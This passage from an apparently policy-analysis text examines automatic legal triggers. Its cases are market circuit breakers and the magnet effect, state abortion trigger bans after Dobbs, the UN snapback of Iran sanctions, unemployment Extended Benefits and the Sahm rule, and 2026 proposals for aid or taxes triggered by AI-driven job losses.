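Analysts complained that China's thresholds were too low and too close together. The United States had learned the same about its own thresholds in October 1997, when trading halted after falls of 4.5 and 7.2 percent and the second halt closed the market for the day. It abandoned those thresholds within months. China adopted nearly the same percentages 18 years later, for a market whose prices normally move more.

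### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

A circuit breaker can speed up a market's fall even if no one panics. Suppose a fund must sell shares today because its clients want their money back. The index is down 6 percent, and the market will close for the day if the fall reaches 7 percent. If the fund sells everything immediately, it will push down the price it gets and lose 0.5 percent. Selling slowly would avoid this loss, but if the market closes first, the fund will have to borrow money overnight and sell tomorrow, at a cost of 2 percent. Selling slowly is better as long as the chance of a closure is below 25 percent, since 0.25 × 2 percent = 0.5 percent. Above that, the fund sells at once. Its sales push the index closer to the 7 percent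 limit, which makes a closure more likely, so some funds that were waiting will also sell.

Traders move the market index toward the threshold even though they would all prefer to avoid the halt, whereas officials in the 1980s gamed the deficit targets by moving the indicator away from the threshold. The Reservoir Act could have a similar effect to the circuit breakers. If the reservoir is at 42 percent in early April, every farmer has a reason to pump extra water while it is still allowed, and together they may push the level below 40 percent and trigger the cut.

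Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) modeled the effect formally in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast company dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth.

An optimist who holds shares with borrowed money needs to be able to sell if bad news arrives, because otherwise he could lose more than he owns. He can't sell once the market is closed, so he must pay off his loans before then. The pessimists have to be willing to hold the shares he gives up, so the closing price depends on their opinion alone, however little of the wealth they own. The optimists anticipate this and start to reduce their borrowing as the price approaches the threshold, which drives the price down further.

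One result surprised the authors: the effect on volatility is stronger when the pessimists are less wealthy. Invented numbers help to show why. Say the optimists value a share at $100 and the pessimists at $80:

| Pessimists' share of wealth | Price in an open market | Price at closure | Drop due to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $90 | $80 | $10 |
| 10 percent | $98 | $80 | $18 |

A market in which nearly everyone is confident thus has further to fall when a halt approaches.

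The model also implies that anyone who sets a threshold using data from before the circuit breaker existed will underestimate how often trading will halt, because traders in that period were not yet reacting to it. GAO's advice to set a budget trigger outside the indicator's normal range has the same weakness if people can respond to the trigger in ways that move the indicator.

The model keeps the market closed until the end of the day, which resembles China's 7 percent rule more than a 15-minute American halt. It also leaves out the confusion and panic that halts are meant to reduce. The paper presents it as a benchmark for the costs of circuit breakers, to which others could add the benefits. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, halts look better in models where some traders know more than others, since a pause can spread information. *Circuit breakers and market runs*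 (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) likens some crashes, in which people sell because they expect others to sell, to bank runs, and treats a halt as the standard tool against such crashes.

### Looking for the effect in 2016 and 2020

The evidence from China mostly supports the critics. Hu and Ming (2025), in *When Do Circuit Breakers Stabilize Markets?*, analyzed the CSI 300 at short intervals and found that the halts significantly increased volatility. In their model, circuit breakers dampen mild shocks but amplify the severe ones they are designed for. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also judge that the halts failed. This evidence comes from two days when traders had many other reasons to sell. Those reasons do less to explain the speed of the second fall, especially on January 7, when it took a single minute.

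*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the model paper, includes a test for the United States that doesn't depend on the few actual halts. It uses transaction data for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading increased, further sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an accelerating rate. Large falls and high volatility tend to come together even without a circuit breaker, so this pattern is weaker evidence of the breaker's effect than it first appears. The acceleration close to the threshold is stronger evidence because the model predicts it.

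The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, at 7 or 13 percent. On March 11, 2020, the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent and turned around before it reached 7. On March 16 it fell 12.18 percent and never reached 13. On all four days with halts, the index kept falling past 7 percent after trading resumed, which the group took as a sign that the threshold had not drawn prices toward it. This last argument is weak because price movements after a halt are poor evidence of why traders sold before it. The two near misses are also limited evidence, but they changed the mind of one member, who had sat on an SEC advisory subcommittee that in 2016 proposed raising the first threshold to 10 percent because of China's experience.

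A World Federation of Exchanges study of the same halts has better evidence, drawn from detailed records of trades and quotes. Its researchers found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in the answer. But the MIT Golub Center, looking at the same days, thought that prices did seem to fall faster as they neared the threshold.

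These results conflict less than they seem to. A 15-minute halt costs a fund very little, but being unable to trade until the next day can cost it a lot. In China, the threshold for closing the market was only 2 percentage points beyond the first halt, compared with 13 in the United States. A magnet effect that was strong in Shanghai and too weak to detect reliably in New York would fit both the theory and most of the data. Nobody knows what would happen as the S&P 500 approached a fall of 20 percent, because that has not happened under the present rule.

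Some economists would change the indicator that triggers a halt. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024), in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, calculate that tying halts to volatility instead of price would weaken the magnet effect. Chen would have regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Either might be a better indicator of panic than price, but Chen's proposal would require someone to decide within minutes what counts as disorderly.

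### Why the American rule lasted

Anyone can see the S&P 500 at any moment, so no official has to judge whether it has fallen 7 percent. This avoids the arguments over forecasts and baselines that surrounded the budget triggers. But it can't fully explain why the American rule has lasted, because the Chinese rule, which lasted four days, also used a public index and halted trading automatically.

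The amount of trading lost to each halt better explains why the American rule survived and China's did not. An American halt lasts 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to organize an override, and investors can then trade again. No group is harmed enough to lobby against the rule, the way doctors lobbied against Medicare's payment formula. China's rule stopped trading for most of two days in its first week.

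Luck and timing probably mattered too. The American rule first halted trading nine years after it took effect, and didn't do so again for another 22 years. By 1997 the exchanges and regulators were used to it, and when it performed badly they changed the thresholds. If it had closed the market twice in its first week in 1988, they might have dropped it as well.

The most useful difference for drafters of other laws is who revises the rule and when. The exchanges and the SEC can change it without Congress, and they did so after each failure, when no one was trying to escape a pending halt. They loosened it in 1998 and tightened it in 2012. Congress, by contrast, loosened the Gramm-Rudman deficit targets in 1987 because it was about to miss them. A legislature could copy the American circuit breaker arrangement fairly easily by requiring a report each time the trigger is met or nearly met,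 and by letting an agency that has nothing to gain from a looser rule adjust the threshold within stated limits.

A public indicator is harder to copy because many dangers have no equivalent of a share index. The AI shutdown orders proposed in 2026, for example, would depend on someone judging that a system had become dangerous.

The circuit breaker's short, reversible action is its hardest feature to copy in a measure that is supposed to last. A circuit breaker only has to give investors time, because they can settle the price themselves once trading resumes. If the Reservoir Act cut irrigation for two weeks instead of a whole season, farmers would mind much less, and hardly anyone would bother to cancel the cut. But if the drought continued, extending the cut would require a new law, which the trigger was meant to make unnecessary.

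## Two triggers that fired years later: state abortion bans and UN sanctions on Iran

Thirteen American states and the United Nations Security Council wrote triggers that depended on a single legal act, unlike a circuit breaker, which depends on a share index that changes every second. A US Supreme Court ruling would trigger the states' abortion bans, and a letter from a government would trigger the Council's procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran. The oldest of the state laws took effect 17 years after it passed, and three European governments used the Council's procedure ten years after the Council adopted it. Supporters did not have to win a new majority in either case.

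### Thirteen bans waiting for one ruling

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion, which made most state bans unenforceable. Some states later passed new bans that would take effect only if the Court overturned *Roe*. The Court did so on June 24, 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

The laws differed mainly in how they would take effect. By KQED's count, three states had immediate bans, three had a 30-day delay and seven needed an official to certify the ruling. The count draws partly on research by the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights.

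| State | Enacted | What started the ban | Took effect in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2005 | The ruling | June 24 |
| Louisiana | 2006 | The ruling | June 24 |
| Kentucky | 2019 | The ruling | June 24 |
| Tennessee | 2019 | 30 days | August 25 |
| Idaho | 2020 | 30 days | August 25 |
| Texas | 2021 | 30 days | August 25 |
| Mississippi | 2007 | Certification | July 7 |
| North Dakota | 2007 | Certification | Never |
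| Arkansas | 2019 | Certification | June 24 |
| Missouri | 2019 | Certification | June 24 |
| Utah | 2020 | Certification | June 24 |
| Oklahoma | 2021 | Certification | June 24 |
| Wyoming | 2022 | Certification | July 27 |

Only four of these laws were passed long before they were triggered. The other nine date from 2019 or later, after new appointments to the Court had made the end of *Roe* look more likely, so their supporters were planning about three years ahead at most.

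Missouri's attorney general needed less than ten minutes to certify, according to the news outlet The 19th (2022). In Wyoming, the attorney general had 30 days to review the ruling and report to the governor, who then had to certify the result to the secretary of state, and the ban began five days later. A hostile official at any of these steps could have stalled, which would have made the trigger work more like a standby power, but none did. The 19th found that by July 5, every state that needed a certification had one except Wyoming, which still had time left.

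### Opinions, judgments and injunctions

The bans in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas took effect 62 days after the Court's opinion. Their 30-day delays ran from the Court's judgment, a short formal document that the Court issued on July 26, about a month after the opinion explaining its reasoning.

North Dakota's attorney general overlooked this distinction when he certified the ruling in June. A state court found that he had acted too early, because the law required him to certify the judgment and he had only the opinion. He certified again on July 27, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Before the new starting date, a judge blocked the ban on constitutional grounds, and the state's supreme court upheld the block. The legislature passed a replacement in 2023, which a judge struck down. The supreme court restored it in November 2025, although three of the five justices thought it unconstitutional.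 North Dakota's constitution requires four justices to strike down a law, which is another default that favors existing law.

Courts in other states also intervened. In Kentucky and Louisiana, judges suspended the bans within a week of *Dobbs*, but both were back in force by August 1. In Utah, a judge issued a 14-day restraining order on the Monday after the ruling, as the ABA Journal reported. A longer order followed, which the state supreme court left in place in 2024. In Wyoming, a judge blocked the ban on the day it took effect. The legislature replaced the ban the next year, and the state supreme court struck down the replacement in January 2026.

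In November 2024, Missouri voters reversed one of the thirteen bans by approving a constitutional amendment that protects abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb. Legislators then put a repeal of that amendment on the November 2026 ballot. All the lasting defeats of these laws came from courts or a popular vote, and no legislature that had enacted a trigger ban later repealed it.

### How much the triggers added

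Republicans controlled both chambers in all thirteen states with trigger laws in 2022, so most of these legislatures could probably have passed a ban after *Dobbs* even without them. Indiana had no trigger law, and its Republican legislature enacted a near-total ban in a special session that ended in early August. If Indiana is typical, a trigger saved supporters about six weeks.

South Carolina's experience suggests that a trigger law saved some states more than that. Republicans controlled that legislature too, but the two chambers could not agree on a near-total ban in the autumn of 2022. The following May they settled for a ban at about six weeks of pregnancy. Legislators who had willingly voted for a strict ban while *Roe* made it symbolic may have hesitated once it would apply to patients. Under a trigger law, the earlier vote takes effect without a new one. Two states are a small sample,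 but they show that one party's control of a legislature does not guarantee a majority for a new ban.

In Texas, the trigger law was partly redundant. A 2021 law already banned most abortions after about six weeks, and clinics stopped providing the rest on the day of the ruling, two months before the trigger law took effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that Attorney General Ken Paxton had argued the state could enforce its pre-*Roe* bans in the meantime.

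Old bans like these are a useful comparison because the legislators who passed them were long dead. Wisconsin had never repealed its nineteenth-century ban, and *Dobbs* seemed to revive it. But the state's governor and attorney general were now Democrats. The attorney general sued, and in 2025 the state's supreme court held that later legislation had displaced the ban. In Michigan, a judge blocked enforcement of a 1931 ban even before *Dobbs*. Voters amended the state constitution to protect abortion rights in November 2022, and a newly Democratic legislature repealed the ban in 2023. Neither ban lasted long after *Dobbs* in a state whose officials and voters no longer wanted it. The comparison is only rough, because these laws were not written as triggers and were legally easier to attack.

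States have used the same kind of clause outside abortion law. In nine states, according to LSE (2022), the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, ends automatically if the federal government reduces its share of the cost. Illinois set the minimum federal share at 90 percent in a 2013 law, according to the University of Virginia's *What Triggers the ‘Trigger Laws’ That Could Ban Abortion?* Congress decides whether that condition is met, and its members know what would follow, so such a trigger might work by discouraging the federal cut, without ever firing.

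### The procedure in Resolution 2231

In July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal and agreed to terminate its earlier sanctions resolutions once international inspectors had confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

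The Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. An ordinary resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Russia or China could therefore have blocked new sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) avoids this with a procedure that became known as "snapback":

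1. A state that participates in the JCPOA notifies the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. If no member submits a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on a draft within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the Council adopts no such resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

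The Security Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so a permanent member can use its veto to end the relief but not to preserve it. Five members can block a change here, compared with three bodies in the toy calculation for the Reservoir Act. If each permanent member independently favored sanctions with probability one half, a new sanctions resolution would pass at most 1 time in 32. Under snapback, the sanctions would return at least 31 times in 32 once a state had given notice. Permanent members tend to vote in blocs, but the difference would still be large if the three Western members always agreed with each other and so did Russia and China. The figures would then be 1 in 4 and 3 in 4.

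The first step is a standby power, and its only indicator is the notifying government's belief. Everything after the notice is a hard trigger. The process continues unless that government reports that the issue has been resolved or the Council decides otherwise.

The procedure was also due to expire with the rest of the resolution on October 18, 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. After that, the old sanctions could no longer return this way.

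### The American notice of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA in May 2018. On August 20, 2020, six days after the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a notice under Resolution 2231. In a legal argument published by the United Nations (2020), the United States claimed that the resolution gave it a fixed right to start the process, which it still held after leaving the deal.

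Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China replied that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Iran Primer reports that 13 of the Council's 15 members objected in letters to its president, Indonesia's ambassador Dian Triansyah Djani. He told the Council that there was no consensus and that he was "not in the position to take further action", according to PBS.

The Council did not vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. The United States argued that the sanctions therefore returned, and announced in September that they were back in force. Other governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

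The United States could have vetoed any draft resolution that continued the sanctions relief, but its veto was useless while the other members refused to accept that the process had begun. Making an action the default works only if the people who must carry it out agree that the trigger has been set off.

### The European notice of 2025

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, had stayed in the deal, so the 2020 objection did not apply to them. They gave notice on August 28, 2025. In their letter (E3, 2025), they described each country as "acting individually" as a participant, presumably to prevent a dispute over whether a group may give notice.

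Britain, France and Germany waited years to trigger snapback, although by their own account Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. In July 2025 they offered to extend the deadline for using it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors do their work and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) repeated the offer and promised to keep negotiating during the 30 days between the notice and the return of sanctions. Like the American budget sequester, snapback was partly a threat meant to produce a deal. The three countries gave notice seven weeks before the power expired, and the approaching deadline probably explains the timing better than anything Iran did that month.

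The Council voted on September 19. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to defeat it. The nine opponents had just enough votes to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The outcome therefore depended on requiring a vote to continue relief rather than a vote to reimpose sanctions.

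A week later, Russia and China tried to override the trigger by proposing to extend Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more diplomacy. The proposal failed by the same vote, 4 to 9. The E3 announced that the six old resolutions had taken effect again at 8 p.m. New York time on September 27, and the European Union reinstated its own sanctions two days later.

Russia's representative had already told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia and China held that the sanctions had ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired in October. Iran's mission to the UN argued that the E3 had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The E3 replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. Britain's representative also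 pointed out that the resolution requires a participant only to give notice of what it believes.

### A sanctions committee that cannot meet

The old resolutions brought back a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The committee did not meet in the following year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Council members could not agree on a chair, and that Russia and China rejected all eight experts UN officials proposed for the panel.

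On September 17, 2026, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favor, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. When nine members had voted against the relief a year earlier, the sanctions returned because they were set to do so unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Monitoring them required a new resolution, which Russia and China could block.

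Unlike Medicare's empty cost-cutting board, the Iran committee has no official who can do its work in its place, so its supporters may have to build a substitute outside the Council. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* mentions a monitoring team of willing countries, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024.

Britain still considers the sanctions binding on every UN member, and governments that agree can enforce them under their own laws, while those that side with Russia and China can treat them as expired. The sanctions have not restored inspections. Since Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The strikes and the war that followed make it hard to judge what the sanctions alone would have achieved.

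### Clear conditions and friendly officials

The Court's overturning of *Roe* and the E3's letter were events that anyone could confirm without forecasting a deficit or estimating trend GDP. The disputes were over the narrower questions of whether an opinion counts as a judgment and whether a country that has left a deal is still a participant. Better drafting could have prevented both disputes, but it is much harder to write a definition that stops people from arguing about a forecast.

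People who wanted the result also had partial control over the condition. Mississippi, which had its own trigger law, asked the Court in *Dobbs* to overturn *Roe*. The E3 decided when to send their letter. Neither trigger needed a new majority when it fired, but the *Dobbs* ruling depended on years of political effort to change who sat on the Court.

Supporters of the bans still controlled the legislatures in June 2022, and in most of the thirteen states they also held the offices responsible for certifying and enforcing the bans. In September 2025, the United States and most of the Security Council supported the E3. Similar legal claims failed or lasted only a few years where the officials needed to carry them out were unwilling, as in Wisconsin in 2022 and on the Council in 2020. The E3 also had a stronger legal case than the United States had in 2020, so allies alone cannot explain their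 success.

Both triggers thus took effect without a new vote while their supporters were still strong. The state laws provide little evidence of what a trigger can do after its supporters have lost power. The Security Council case provides some, because Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231 but opposed its use ten years later. They could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they have kept the committee from meeting ever since.

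## Unemployment benefits that extend automatically, and versions proposed for AI job losses

Legislators can also write a trigger that gives people money. Since 1970, the US Extended Benefits program has paid unemployment benefits for longer in states where unemployment is high. Recipients have no reason to ask Congress to stop it, unlike the doctors who faced Medicare cuts. Its main failing is that it starts too rarely and ends too soon, so Congress has kept passing emergency programs alongside it. In 2026, OpenAI and several Democratic politicians proposed similar triggers for jobs lost to AI.

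### The two unemployment tests

Regular benefits usually last up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits adds 13 weeks, or 20 where unemployment is especially high, and the state and federal governments normally each pay half, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

The program uses two measures of unemployment. One is the insured rate, the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of the workers the system covers. According to the Hawaii Department of Labor, a state must pay the extra 13 weeks if this rate has averaged at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks of the two previous years.

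The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the total unemployment rate, the one reported in the news, from a monthly survey that also counts jobless people who have used up their benefits or never qualified for any. States may adopt a second test that extends benefits when this rate averages at least 6.5 percent over three months and is at least 110 percent of the rate in the same months of either of the two previous years. If the average reaches 8 percent, the extension grows to 20 weeks.

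The total unemployment rate is usually much higher than the insured rate, so its threshold is easier to reach. In 2009 the insured rate peaked at about 5 percent nationally, while the total rate reached 10 percent. States normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives them a reason to keep their triggers hard to reach. Only 12 states had adopted the total-rate test before 2009, when Congress temporarily agreed to pay the full cost. Another 26 states and the District of Columbia then adopted it, many of them only for as long as the full federal funding lasted.

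The US Department of Labor applies the tests and announces the result. Neither Congress nor the state has to approve the extension, so this is a hard trigger.

### A state stuck at 9 percent

A look-back rule requires unemployment to exceed its level in earlier years. It directs help to places where jobs have recently become scarcer, and it keeps a state with permanently high unemployment from paying extended benefits forever. But the comparison years move forward over time. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 5 to 9 percent and stays there. The table shows the rate the state needs to qualify under the second test, which is 6.5 percent or 110 percent of the lowest earlier rate, whichever is higher.

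| Year at 9 percent | Needed with a two-year look-back | Extension | Needed with a three-year look-back | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.5% | Yes | 6.5% | Yes |
| Second | 6.5% | Yes | 6.5% | Yes |
| Third | 9.9% | No | 6.5% | Yes |
| Fourth | 9.9% | No | 9.9% | No |

In the third year, jobs are as scarce as before, but unemployment was 9 percent in both comparison years, so the state would need a rate of 9.9 percent to keep the extension. Its unemployed workers lose the extra weeks of benefits when many of them have been out of work longest.

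Many states were about to face this problem in late 2010, so Congress temporarily let them look back three years. As the table shows, a longer lookback only postpones the problem. By 2012 the third year back was 2009, when unemployment was already high, so states began to lose the extension while the national rate was still around 8 percent.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* compares unemployment with its previous low, so the baseline, 5 percent in the example, stays the same however long the slump lasts. The institute, a think tank that favors stronger protections for workers, would also require the share of people in their prime working years who have a job to be rising before a tier of benefits ends. Otherwise, benefits could stop because discouraged people had given up looking for work, which lowers the unemployment rate.

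The insured rate has a similar flaw. Suppose a state has 2 million covered workers and 100,000 of them lose their jobs in April, raising the insured rate by 5 points. By November, 80,000 are still jobless but have used up their regular benefits and moved to a federal extension. They no longer count toward the insured rate, so it falls as if they had found work.

*Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes how this happened in Minnesota in 2020. The share of people reporting unemployment to the state held fairly steady, while the share collecting regular benefits fell quickly. In December the Department of Labor announced that the state's Extended Benefits would end. The indicator fell as unemployment lasted longer, without anyone manipulating it.

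### Emergency programs in 2008 and 2020

Congress had extended benefits by special legislation before 1970, and the permanent trigger in Extended Benefits did not make this unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists four more emergency programs after Extended Benefits was created, and Congress passed others in 2002, 2008 and 2020.

The 2008 program ran from July 2008 to December 2013. Congress amended it eleven times, according to the count of laws in the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions*. Isaacs, Whittaker and Shelton (2010), in *Temporary Extension of Unemployment Benefits*, record that its authorization ended on November 27, 2010. National unemployment was then above 9 percent. Congress renewed the program about three weeks later, in the same law that loosened the look-back rule and extended the expiring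 Bush tax cuts.

Congress moved much faster in March 2020, when it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended how long people could collect them, and covered gig workers, who normally cannot claim. But the $600 expired at the end of July, with unemployment still above 10 percent, because Congress had set an end date instead of an unemployment rate at which the payments would stop.

In both crises, Congress started a program and then had trouble keeping it going. A trigger may therefore be most useful in the second or third year of a slump, when the policy window has closed but people are still out of work. But the two-year look-back cuts off Extended Benefits at about that point.

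### The Sahm rule

Extended Benefits goes only to people who have lost a job. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed sending money to individuals across the country as soon as a formula signaled a recession. The formula, now known as the Sahm rule, signals a recession when the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous twelve months.

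The main argument for such payments is that they arrive quickly. Households spend much of the money soon after receiving it, which supports other people's jobs, so a payment in the first months of a recession can do more good than the same payment a year later. Economists often need many months to declare that a recession has begun, and Congress may need longer to agree on a response. In past data, the rule signaled every US recession since 1970 within a few months of its start.

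The Sahm rule then signaled a recession that did not occur. Unemployment in May, June and July 2024 was 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent, an average of 4.13, which was 0.53 percentage points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6. Sahm had doubted the signal because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, which can raise unemployment even without layoffs.

Under her proposal, the first year's payments would have totaled about 0.7 percent of GDP, or roughly $200 billion in 2024. The government would have spent that money in a growing economy soon after high inflation, and would have had difficulty recovering it. A false alarm costs far less with Extended Benefits, because only people still out of work after 26 weeks can claim them. Drafters could raise the threshold for recession payments, but they would then start later in real recessions.

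A formula can also be slower than a legislature. Congress approved payments to most households in late March 2020, but the Sahm rule did not signal a recession until the April unemployment figures came out in May.

### Triggers proposed for AI job losses

In April 2026, OpenAI published a list of policy ideas. One of them, summarized in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, was for cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The condition requires AI to be the cause, but the summary leaves open what would count as disruption and who would set the thresholds. Settling those details is most of the work of designing a trigger. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and invited others to develop them.

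Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend" the same month. It would make direct payments to Americans "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The money would come partly from a tax on AI use and from government stakes in AI companies. Particle.news' *New York Candidate Unveils ‘AI Dividend’ Tied to Measured Job Loss* lists several possible indicators:

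- a lasting drop in the share of people who work or are looking for work
- a squeeze on wages in sectors exposed to AI
- productivity gains without matching job growth

Official statistics cover much of this, but someone would still have to decide which sectors are exposed and how long a drop must last. Each indicator can also move for other reasons, as when an aging population lowers the share of people in work.

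Bores compares the plan to fire insurance. He also thinks it will be too late for a policy response once mass displacement has happened and wealth has become more concentrated. The usual view is nearly the opposite, that a crisis creates the opportunity for a response. Both could be true, since mass layoffs would draw attention to the problem while the companies that profited would have more money to spend on politics. Political committees funded by AI billionaires were already spending heavily against Bores.

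Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, released in October 2026, relies mostly on the unemployment rate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics already measures. Benefits would last 52 weeks if the rate reached 8.5 percent, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Congress would set the threshold, and nobody would have to show that AI had caused the unemployment.

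The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would also revise the triggers for Extended Benefits, have the federal government pay the program's full cost, and protect it from sequesters. Under current law, these automatic spending cuts can reduce benefits that the triggers have just extended.

A separate part of Wyden's bill does depend on why a worker lost their job, and would support those displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, cites reports of up to 26 additional weeks of support and of income support lasting up to two years.

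Much of the bill predates the current worry about AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) describes it as building on Wyden's earlier plan to reform unemployment insurance, which he presented as preparation for recessions. In Kingdon's terms, he attached an existing solution to a new problem. The bill may still fail because Democrats lack a Senate majority. In an October poll, nearly 80 percent of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important, but that does not mean a majority supports this bill.

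In February 2026, Senator Brian Schatz's office described a planned bill with another unemployment trigger. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), it would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Regulators and grant programs would then have to give priority to effects on employment. Officials would have wide discretion over how to do this, so the automatic response could still be small.

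### A tax that rises with unemployment

Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. It would tax large AI companies to fund grants to create jobs in fields such as housing and child care. The tax would start before any job losses occurred, but its rate would rise with unemployment.

The tax would start at 2 percent of the market value of the tokens a company processed (the units of text in which companies measure AI use) or 3 percent of what it charged for AI services, whichever was more, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. A company that processed $10 billion worth of tokens but charged only $5 billion would owe $200 million, because the 3 percent rate would yield only $150 million. Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that the two measures would stop companies from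 avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

The rates would rise once U-4, an official measure of unemployment, exceeded 5 percent. U-4 includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them, so job losses are less likely to disappear from the figure when people give up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure, and the companies that pay the tax have no part in measuring it. But the bureau's independence is not guaranteed. President Trump dismissed its commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

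Casar said the tax would rise if AI caused significant job loss, but U-4 counts unemployment from every cause. If an oil shock put people out of work, AI companies would pay a higher rate. They could fairly object, and they have plenty of lobbyists to press their case, which the unemployed do not. The Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and mass unemployment might be called one.

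The jobs program could also reduce its own funding. The people it employed would no longer count as unemployed, so U-4 would fall, and the tax rate would fall with it. But the bill favors permanent jobs, whose wages would still need funding after the rate fell.

Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports the bill, argues that the tax would raise little if predictions of mass job losses proved wrong (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Others doubt that it would raise enough if those losses did occur. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption and do less than supporters hope. They would rather change how the government taxes capital in general.

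### Whether the cause should matter

A trigger that covers only job losses caused by AI needs evidence that is hard to get. Suppose a company buys an AI system for its call center, loses some customers and moves part of the work abroad in the same year, then lays off 40 people. Even its managers may not know how many of the 40 lost their jobs to AI. It is even harder to count the people the company would otherwise have hired, or the workers at a nearby café that loses its lunch trade.

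Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to help workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade, but they first had to petition the Labor Department and show that trade was the cause. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that OpenAI's proposal of aid for "industry-specific displacement" could repeat that program's narrow eligibility rules. Will Raderman of Searchlight and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center would instead expand existing programs for all workers.

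The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, written by Mary Beech in October 2026, also favors help for people who lose a job "for any reason". It adds that Congress might fail to renew a separate program for AI job losses. Congress let the authorization for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022. More people would defend a general program, since anyone might need it.

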